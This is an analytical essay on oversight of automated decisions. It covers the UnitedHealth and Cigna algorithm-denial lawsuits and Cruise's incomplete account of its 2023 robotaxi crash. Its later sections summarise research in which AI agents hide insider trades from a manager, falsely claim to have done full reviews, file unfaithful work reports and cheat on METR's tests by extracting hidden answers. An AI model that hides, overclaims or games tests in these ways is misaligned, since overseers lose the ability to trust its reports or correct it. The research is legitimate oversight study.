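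Glennette Kell's case shows that a patient can win an appeal and still lose coverage. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth told her on 14 September 2023 that it would stop paying for her nursing care. An outside reviewer overturned that decision on 27 September, but the company had sent her a second denial the day before. She lost her next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. A dashboard would show her first appeal as a corrected mistake. The patients allege that UnitedHealth routinely issued new denials after successful appeals. That practice would also make the dashboard figures look better, because each extra denial lowers the share that are overturned.

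Of the first five patients in the complaint, only Kell and one other won a formal appeal. This doesn't disprove the 90% figure, since patients who win and keep their coverage have little reason to sue.

### What a random re-review would measure

To estimate the error rate, the insurer would need independent doctors to decide a random sample of denied claims again, including claims the patients never appealed. If the doctors found 200 of 1,000 denials wrong, the error rate would be about 20%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Samples can still miss rare but serious mistakes, as the refund example showed.

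The doctors reviewing the sample need the full medical file for each claim, and they shouldn't see the software's recommendation. The sample should include some approved claims so that the doctors can't assume the insurer denied them all. Two doctors should judge each claim separately, because the company needs to know how often doctors disagree with each other before it treats a mismatch with one doctor's judgment as a software error. At half an hour per file, one doctor would need 500 hours to review 1,000 claims. That is five times as long as Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on 300,000 claims, but paying for it would be a small expense for a large insurer.

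With nH Predict, the doctors would have to judge whether the patient still needed care on the day coverage ended, using only what the insurer could have known then. One patient's outcome can't show whether the decision was right. Carol Clemens, who is also suing UnitedHealth, fell three days after she went home from a nursing facility, but patients also fall after stays of the right length. But if, across thousands of patients, those whose coverage ended early fell or returned to hospital more often, that would be a warning worth reporting to a board.

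### The case against Cigna

On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* go forward. The patients belonged to employer health plans governed by the federal law ERISA. They claimed that Cigna owed them the benefits it had refused, had breached its fiduciary duty to follow the plans' terms, and had broken California's unfair competition law.

The claims for benefits failed because the patients hadn't identified specific plan terms that entitled them to the treatment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*. The fiduciary-duty and unfair-competition claims survived for some of the patients. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Those patients could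 therefore continue suing over how Cigna had decided their claims.

Three of the six patients lost those surviving claims because Drozd accepted a sworn statement that PxDx had never reviewed their insurance claims. The statement came from Julie Kessel, one of Cigna's medical officers. She said that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the billing codes and the coverage policy, and that Cigna had sent these three patients no such letter. The patients had no evidence to the contrary. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

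A patient who receives a denial can't tell what produced it. Randall Rentsch got a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim, but he says he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's article. Kessel's account suggests that Cigna could count its PxDx denials by counting such letters, so its managers could easily have given directors that number.

Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh were the only named plaintiffs left by August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun to question its witnesses for this case and *Snyder* together. The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients to ask the court's permission to sue on behalf of a class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

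### The case against UnitedHealth

In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the patients' seven claims on 13 February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. The other two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, survived because the court could resolve them by reading the insurance documents (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Those documents said that UnitedHealth's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on patients' care. The judge remarked that the documents described this process "without mention of any artificial intelligence" (Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*).

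The case therefore depends on whether UnitedHealth's staff really made the decisions, and either side could win regardless of how many denials were medically wrong. A judgment may not establish nH Predict's error rate.

Patients normally have to take a Medicare dispute through four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of these patients had. Tunheim excused them, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the last level. He had to accept these allegations as true at this stage. If both are true, the company also avoided any final ruling against its methods. Managers would have had to explain such a ruling to the board.

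The two sides then fought over documents. UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors in the named patients' own cases, and the court refused. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, the magistrate judge ordered the company to produce, among other things:

- its policies on post-acute claims in nursing facilities since January 2017, before it used nH Predict;
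- documents on whether its designers meant nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions;
- the savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth;
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended how much care patients should get.

UnitedHealth didn't have to hand over the system's source code, rules or data, so the case is less likely to reveal how nH Predict weighs a patient's condition. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company later got until 29 April to produce the required documents. Companies give such documents to the other side's lawyers, not to the public, so outsiders mostly have to wait until somebody quotes them in court.

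UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage. It also said that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Several denials in their complaint concern inpatient rehabilitation, so, as at Cigna, some patients may have blamed a system that played no part in the decision.

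The patients now want damages for the extra premiums they say they paid for human reviews they didn't get. UnitedHealth's defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The patients objected in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had raised this defence more than a year too late, and that the doctrine needn't apply to a practice the regulator never heard about. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that the magistrate judge allowed the defence on 1 September. What UnitedHealth told Medicare's administrators about nH Predict may now affect how much it has to pay in damages.

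### What the directors may have known

The patients sued the companies rather than their directors and can win without proving what any director knew, so their cases reveal little about either board.

UnitedHealth had an internal AI Review Board, separate from its board of directors. The company argued that the AI Review Board's work was irrelevant to the patients' claims. The magistrate judge disagreed and ordered the company to produce the documents on how the AI Review Board had overseen nH Predict and the names of its members. Her order doesn't specify whether the AI Review Board reported to the directors. Boeing's Safety Review Board allegedly did not report to that company's directors.

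A US Senate subcommittee's staff reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong, because the company might have been paying for unnecessary stays before. But managers could have reported the rate to the board each quarter, and directors could then have noticed the increase without reading any patient's file. It would have given them good reason to ask for a re-review of randomly selected denials.

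By the time of the Senate report, the directors of both companies had very probably heard of the allegations, which had been in the news since 2023, but that doesn't mean they knew whether the allegations were true. If a board had asked managers whether doctors still made the decisions, the managers could have said yes and shown it the doctors' signatures. An outside audit of the paperwork alone wouldn't have helped much either.

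Directors' own liability depends partly on whether nominal review breaks the law or only disappoints customers. The Cigna patients cite a California statute that they say requires a competent licensed physician to make any denial based on medical necessity. If they are right, a board that learned of 1.2-second reviews would have faced a legal risk as well as a business one. UnitedHealth Group is a Delaware corporation, so its shareholders can demand books and records showing what its directors read about nH Predict.

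## Cruise and the first account of a robotaxi crash

In October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged an injured woman about 20 feet. Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM), operated the taxi. Cruise's senior executives were discussing the dragging by 6:45 the next morning, but for much of that day employees still gave journalists an earlier account in which the car had stopped at once. They also sent the federal road-safety agency a written report that omitted the dragging.

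Most of what outsiders know about Cruise's first account of the crash comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM jointly hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in a filing with a California regulator, together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It didn't interview any regulators, so on disputed points the report mostly gives Cruise's side.

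### What the car did

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a woman started across 5th Street against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and paused in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph. The Nissan carried her along for 1.7 seconds and then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Its driver fled. Exponent reconstructed what happened next:

1. The woman landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It could have avoided her only by braking at that instant, but it started half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.
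2. To work out where the impact had occurred, the software relied on lidar, sensors that measure distance with laser light. They had a view only of her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software wrongly recorded a collision with the side of the car.
3. The left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped. After a frontal collision it would have made an emergency stop. After a side collision, its software told it to get out of traffic by pulling over in the outermost lane.
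4. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position. After less than a tenth of a second the car moved off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman with it.
5. One rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car for good, almost nine seconds after the first impact.

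A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because it detected a fault in itself. Otherwise it might have driven up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. An account that ended when the car first stopped therefore favoured Cruise, because it covered only the part of the accident for which the company was largely cleared. The people who first wrote that account did not know it was incomplete.

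### Who knew, and what they told others

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. At 12:16 am, staff drafted a line for journalists saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

Better evidence already existed. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car ended up. His photographs reached the company's incident database at 2:23 am, but Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish whether any of the employees who opened the database looked at them. The car's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 am, but nobody knew because the system sent no alert until 6:28, when it had finished uploading everything else from the car.

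Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. The table follows the news from there, on 3 October:

| Time | Inside Cruise | To outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 3:45 am | Wood posts his conclusion in a chat channel with 77 members | The press statement of 12:53 am, which omits the dragging, stands |
| 6:00–6:45 am | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting that discusses it; the chief operating officer messages six leaders, including chief executive Kyle Vogt | Senior leaders decide not to amend the statement |
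| 10:30 am | The team briefing the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has prepared an answer about the dragging | NHTSA sees a video that breaks off early; nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 am | Some of those briefing California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) know | Nobody mentions it to the DMV |
| 12:05–12:40 pm | Engineers show executives a chart of the second movement | An employee calls the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and doesn't mention it |
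| 2:37 pm | Cruise has sent NHTSA the full video an hour earlier | Cruise's written report to NHTSA omits the dragging |
| 3:30 pm | Two of four employees at a briefing see the full video for the first time | City transport, police and fire officials see the car move again and ask about it |

Cruise planned to play the full video at the briefings and wait for questions. Wood played it for NHTSA from home on a poor internet connection. The video kept freezing, and at least two people recalled that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed. According to a colleague's notes, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly" before that meeting. When nobody at NHTSA asked about it, the team did not raise it, and afterwards marked the question "not discussed" in its talking points.

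The DMV, which issued Cruise's driverless permits, later wrote that the video it saw had ended at the first stop. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended said they had shown the full version, though some remembered it freezing. A search of Wood's computer couldn't establish which version had played. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video but the officials had probably been unable to see the dragging. The CPUC and Cruise also disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the commission the video that day.

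The video played properly at the last briefing, which was with the city agencies. The officials noticed the second movement, had Cruise replay the video as many as six times, and asked whether the woman was under the moving car. Cruise's approach could therefore work only if the connection was stable and the officials watched closely. No executive gathered the teams afterwards to compare what each agency had learned, and the crisis team disbanded that evening.

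### How the old account survived

In the earlier cases, information was lost as people summarised it for their superiors. At Cruise, new facts reached senior people quickly, but nobody made sure that they replaced the first account. That account stayed in use in two ways, one more deliberate than the other.

Vogt and other leaders discussed whether to amend the press statement. One participant recalled that they decided against it because editing an agreed statement would hurt their credibility. Press staff then used the line that the car had come to a "complete stop" well into the afternoon, and several outlets published it. On 5 October, a *Forbes* reporter asked whether the car had dragged the woman, and Cruise chose not to reply. It dropped the line from its talking points only on 13 October, after a company lawyer objected.

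The written reports to NHTSA are more instructive, because the second one also left out the dragging, apparently without anyone deciding that it should. Federal rules require a first report within a day and updates after 10 and 30 days, and the reports must describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he hadn't known about the dragging. He sent the first draft to two lawyers who did know. The draft came back with edits, such as "launching" the pedestrian changed to "deflecting", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

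For the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues in a chat whether there were any updates and whether there was any news of the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no," meaning no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to answer both questions, found no updates in the incident database and told NHTSA on 10 October that nothing had changed. *Forbes* had published a local politician's claim about the dragging four days earlier.

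Cruise's rules made this error likely. The paralegal needed a superior's approval to change the narrative but not to leave it unchanged, so repeating an outdated account was easier than correcting it. After an accident, the approved wording is usually the oldest and least informed. Even so, many companies probably have similar rules, because it seems sensible to check new wording more carefully than approved wording.

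To fix this, Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer and a regulatory lawyer approve every accident report, and that Cruise file amended reports as it learned more. A company would also need a list of everyone who had received the earlier version, because amending the report to NHTSA would not have corrected the "complete stop" statement that journalists had received.

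### What the boards heard

Quinn Emanuel addressed its report to the boards of Cruise and two related companies, GM Cruise Holdings and General Motors Holdings. The report describes in detail what engineers, lawyers and executives did, but not what any of these boards, or GM's own, heard before 25 October 2023, when Cruise and GM hired the firm. Directors may have received the full facts on the first morning, the "complete stop" version or nothing. A director who called the company at 8 am on 3 October could have heard either version, depending on who answered.

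The following weeks are better documented. Quinn Emanuel gave the boards of Cruise and GM spoken updates and recommendations during its investigation. Around 1 November, after a conversation with GM, Cruise's chief legal officer asked to see the first NHTSA report, which he hadn't yet reviewed. One of his lawyers thought the 30-day report could omit the dragging because a recall notice would soon cover it. GM pressed further, and Cruise said in the report it filed on 3 November that the car had pulled the woman forward.

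GM owned about 79% of GM Cruise Holdings, but Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely ran itself. By the time GM's intervention corrected the federal record, a month after the crash, the DMV had already suspended Cruise. Quinn Emanuel's report doesn't address whether GM could have intervened sooner.

### Mistake or concealment?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise had tried to mislead regulators. Luu compared five news stories with the report and suspected that four were written by people who hadn't read it, so press summaries are a poor guide to the firm's findings.

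Good evidence supports this conclusion. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials the same day, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. Before the NHTSA meeting, employees wrote that they didn't want to "be accused of hiding the ball".

But Quinn Emanuel also found some signs that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging. When the DMV later asked for footage from nine cameras, Cruise first showed it six views, none from the low front cameras, which showed the dragging most clearly. Employees had discussed technical problems with producing the video, and Cruise uploaded the full version later that day, after officials complained.

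The firm's conclusion also covers only regulators, not the press. Senior leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman and chose not to tell journalists. Quinn Emanuel called the resulting account "untrue and inappropriate". The explanations the firm gave don't rule out a decision to stay quiet. People who see a regulator as an opponent tend to answer only the questions it asks. The team briefing NHTSA expected a question about the dragging and knew that the video had failed, so bad internet doesn't explain why nobody mentioned the dragging.

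Ten months later, in November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the earlier report. The charge concerned Cruise's written report to NHTSA. Prosecutors agreed that employees had tried to show NHTSA the full video and that technical difficulties had prevented it.

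The announcement doesn't identify whose intent this was, and the paralegal said he hadn't known the facts. Cruise made the admission in a deferred prosecution agreement, and a company can have good reasons to accept a charge this way even if it might have won at trial. No court tested the evidence. But Cruise admitted to the offence, including the intent, so the Quinn Emanuel report doesn't settle whether the omission was innocent.

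### Permits, penalties and investors

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, effective immediately, citing the cars' risk to pedestrians and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations in every city and recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt resigned in November. By late January 2024, much of the senior leadership and 11 employees involved in the briefings had left, and Cruise had cut 24% of its staff.

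The penalties were small by comparison:

- In January 2024, Cruise offered $75,000 to settle with the CPUC, in a case that Fortune (2024) reported could bring a fine of $1.5 million.
- In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*.
- In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the $500,000 criminal fine. For three years it also had to run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually, or prosecutors could revive the charge. They gave it credit for publishing its investigation and for no longer employing the people it had identified as responsible.

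In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the crash and its aftermath can't have been the only reasons. But by then Cruise had lost much of a year in which it had planned to expand.

GM's investors had meanwhile brought a securities class action under the same fraud rule that Zillow's investors used. According to the ruling published by FindLaw, they accused GM, Cruise and executives of both, including GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, of misleading people who bought GM securities between 24 February 2021 and 8 November 2023. On 28 March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar let part of the case continue. Lawyers for the investors give differing accounts of that ruling. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* lists statements about the crash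 among those the investors had plausibly challenged, while Robbins LLP's *General Motors Company* mentions only claims about how autonomous the cars were.

GM's executives then asked the judge to drop them from the suit because the remaining statements came from Cruise's leaders (Muyskens, 2025, *GM Execs Want Out Of Cruise Securities Fraud Suit*). In February 2026 she dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives for that reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). The dismissal protected GM from claims over its subsidiary's statements, even though the investors had bought GM's own securities.

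The claims against Cruise and its former leaders continue, and no court has found that any of them committed fraud. The investors have asked to sue as a class. On 1 September 2026, Cruise argued that the lead plaintiffs had no standing to bring the case (Chiem, 2026, *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*).

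## Experiments on whether AI agents report what they did

People wrote the misleading accounts in every case so far, but a company can now let an AI agent report on the agent's own work. Managers may then know what the agent did only from its report. Researchers test such reports by recording everything an agent does and comparing the record with its final report.

### A simulated trading desk

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, rebuilt part of the experiment and describes how it worked:

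1. The instructions gave GPT-4 the role of Alpha, an AI investment manager under pressure to perform.
2. A character called Sally tipped it off about a merger that wasn't yet public. Trading on such a tip is illegal.
3. GPT-4 decided whether to trade.
4. It then reported the trade to its manager, Amy.

GPT-4 traded on the tip and gave Amy a different reason for the trade, although its instructions didn't tell it to lie. The researchers also varied the instructions, from favouring profit to strongly discouraging insider trading, which substantially changed how often GPT-4 made the trade.

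In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same scenario to test seven models newer than GPT-4. They ran each model 100 times under every combination of four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to its survival or a high risk of getting caught. They also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and reported it.

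| | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, after trading on it | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Still hid it when the manager asked directly | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Single agents made the illegal trade in 35% of runs and hid the reason in nine out of ten of those runs. A manager who relied on the written reports would have learned of insider trading in only about 3% of all runs.

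Teams were about as likely as single agents to hide a trade, but they traded twice as often. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers divided the work, since the first agent's job included passing on private information. Telling the agents to behave ethically didn't reliably help. Teams whose survival was under threat kept up the false account in 80% of runs even when their instructions stressed compliance.

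The seven models are smaller and older than the ones most companies would buy today, and the researchers used another language model to judge whether each report was deceptive. They also found a partial remedy in training the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. This lowered the figure for teams in the last row from 62% to 30%, and a further round of training lowered it to 15%.

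### Claiming to have read every file

Few business reports hide a crime, and in a more ordinary kind of false report, the agent claims work it never did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks that involved reviewing sets of files, such as auditing the code of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Every set was small enough for the models to handle, and all the tools worked. The instructions put no pressure on the agent, but asked it to report how it had scoped its review.

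A program listed the files the agent had opened, counting a file even if the agent saw only one line of it. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, then compared this list with the agent's report. The method doesn't require anyone to guess what the agent intended.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It could still have reported honestly by admitting the gap, but only about a fifth of the incomplete reviews did so. These are the results for six of the models:

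| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% |

Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its figures come from only 40 runs, compared with 100 for each of the other models. Grok rarely made a false statement, but its reports usually didn't mention the gap, so a company that checked them only for false statements would greatly overestimate its honesty.

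The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, at 77%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to check the files again.

The agents covered more files when the researchers required the main agent to hand parts of the review to subagents (other agents that it starts and supervises). But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agents didn't disclose the gap.

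The developers describe this behaviour in system cards, the documents in which they publish a model's test results and known faults. Smyth and colleagues quote the card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

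An earlier experiment, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gave 11 models tasks they couldn't finish because tools were broken or files were missing, and another model judged the answers. When an agent couldn't open the file it needed, it answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases on average. When the task was to download and analyse a document that didn't exist, agents invented the document and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never saved an invented document without labelling it as synthetic, but it hid its failure to open a file in 62.5% of cases.

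Two of the findings bear directly on how companies ask for reports. Many of the tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Dropping that requirement cut the rate of hidden failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two others. A reporting template with a box for the result and none for "could not do this" may therefore encourage invented results. Telling the three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also cut the rate, by 33 to 48 percentage points, but between 25% and 50% of cases still contained a hidden failure.

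### Reports from real programming work

Laboratory tasks may be unusually hard or strange, so the best evidence on everyday use comes from real conversations between programmers and their coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 435 work reports from a collection of such conversations. One researcher compared each report with the agent's records, and another checked the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

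In one conversation, a programmer's database was missing its tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The programmer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. A manager who checked only whether the agent had changed the code would have found nothing wrong.

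Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a programmer challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. About 69% of those claims overstated success. Sorting out each case took 4.3 more messages from the programmer on average, plus about 13 minutes of the agent's working time. It took so little effort only because the programmer noticed the problem. A manager who gets a weekly summary can't test the agent's claims directly, for example by restarting a server to see whether it works.

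Suppose a manager's summary draws on ten such reports. If 37% of reports contain an unfaithful claim and the errors are independent, the chance that none of the ten contains one is about 1% (0.63^10 ≈ 0.01). Many of the unfaithful claims would be too minor to matter, but the summary wouldn't show which ones.

### When the truth is unwelcome

AI agents at work often have a reason to report good news, because someone has set a deadline or wants a particular answer. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using 1,532 tasks, each written in two versions. Both versions had the same facts and tools, but one added pressure, a reward, a lack of checks or a conflict between goals. In one example, an agent assessing a claim learns that the department wants it to keep the original conclusion without reopening the review. An honest response was possible in every task.

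All nine models gave false or misleading accounts more often in the second version, by an average of 42 percentage points. The effect was largest in long tasks where new facts arrived during the work. In those tasks, the rate rose from 1.5% to 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 3% to over 99% for Grok 4.5, and from 58% to 83% for Claude Opus 5. Under the added conditions, agents misled in 73% of tasks in finance and organisational management but in 37% of software engineering tasks. The researchers suggest that software tests expose false claims quickly, whereas checking a financial or legal report may mean reconstructing many steps. If so, agents mislead most often in the kinds of work that directors mainly read about.

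Opus 5's rate of deception fell from 59% with one inducement to 19% with four at once, because it refused the task more often. A company that tests an agent with a crude temptation to lie may therefore get a reassuring result, even though an ordinary sales target would still lead the agent to mislead.

A language model judged these results too, although it agreed with human volunteers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

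None of these percentages can be applied to a company's own reports. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The models' ranking also changes between experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol misled in 56% of all file reviews but in only 1.5% of the long tasks without added pressure, while the figures for Opus 5 were 36% and 58%. So a vendor's claim that its model is the most honest could hold for only some tests.

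The experiments also leave out controls that many companies have. If the retailer's refund agent misreported the total it had paid out, the accounts department could compare its figure with the bank's. But nobody outside the company has a record of whether the agent opened each customer's photograph. None of the researchers followed a false report up to a board, so they can't say how many such reports would have reached one or what harm they would have done.

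### Error, training and strategy

An agent can give a false report for at least three reasons, and a company would need a different remedy for each.

It may simply be wrong, like the agent that misjudged its own database repair. More testing of the work helps with this.

Its training may also have rewarded the appearance of success. Developers train agents partly by scoring their attempts, and if the scorer can't tell whether the agent did the work, a confident account of an unfinished task can score better than an honest admission. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by an earlier model, o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. The training tasks may instead have been easy enough for agents to finish, so claims of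 success were always true and agents never learned to withhold false ones. Smyth and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right.

The third reason is strategy, where the agent misleads to influence the reader. One sign of this would be a report that changes with what the reader already knows, since plain error wouldn't produce that pattern. Shkolnikov asked two models in the trading scenario whether they had received inside information. Google's Gemma 4 had a 33 percentage point higher preference for hiding the tip when the prompt stated that Amy knew nothing about it than when she already knew. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, the preference was 13 points higher.

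But the effect shrank to 8 points and 1 point when he phrased the question negatively. Instructions to maximise returns also made the models hide the tip more often even when hiding it would lose money, which doesn't fit the idea that they were acting strategically. He argues that researchers too easily infer a plan from a result. If a program flipped one coin to decide whether to trade and another to decide whether to admit it, it would look deceitful a quarter of the time, and with biased coins it could look deceitful much more often. In his view, no experiment has yet shown that a model had a deceptive aim of its own, rather than one that came from its prompt or training.

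He is probably right about that, but Amy would be just as badly informed either way. The difference matters for testing, because a company can find errors with routine tasks, but to find strategic reports it has to include tasks in which the truth is unwelcome and vary what the agent believes the reader knows.

Comparing the report with the agent's records helps in all three cases. Yang and colleagues built software that uses GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model, to make this comparison. On 419 reports it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to look for false claims. This check depends on complete records, so a company would have to keep them where the agent can't edit them.

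### One model, three scores

Directors are more likely to see an agent's test score than its work reports, and the score can also depend on how evaluators treated dishonest results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026).

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR can estimate the length at which the success rate falls to 50%. A model with an 11-hour horizon would fail half of its 11-hour tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that a company can trust it with them. It also doesn't mean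 that the model can run for 11 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or breaks a task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

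| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much because long tasks are few and strongly affect the estimate. Suppose a model attempts the 20 longest tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on ten and fails four. Its success rate on them is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 60% if the evaluator excludes those attempts and 80% if the evaluator counts them as successes. At 60% or 80%, the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks available, so the evaluator has to guess at what task length the rate would fall to 50%.

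METR doesn't consider any of its three numbers robust, but a board paper could quote one of them accurately and a director would have no way of knowing about the other two. The lowest is probably the most useful to a company that wants tasks done within the rules. Even that one counts cheating the same as failure, although a failed task is usually easy to see and one completed by cheating may look finished.

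METR also noted that the model had concealed misbehaviour. It found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would detect something worse. METR wrote that if a later model seemed better behaved, it might only have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation before publication because METR had used confidential information. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

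### How carefully people approve an agent's actions

A company that doesn't trust an agent's reports can require a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. This works only if the person notices when something is wrong.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users to approve commands. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the firm replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

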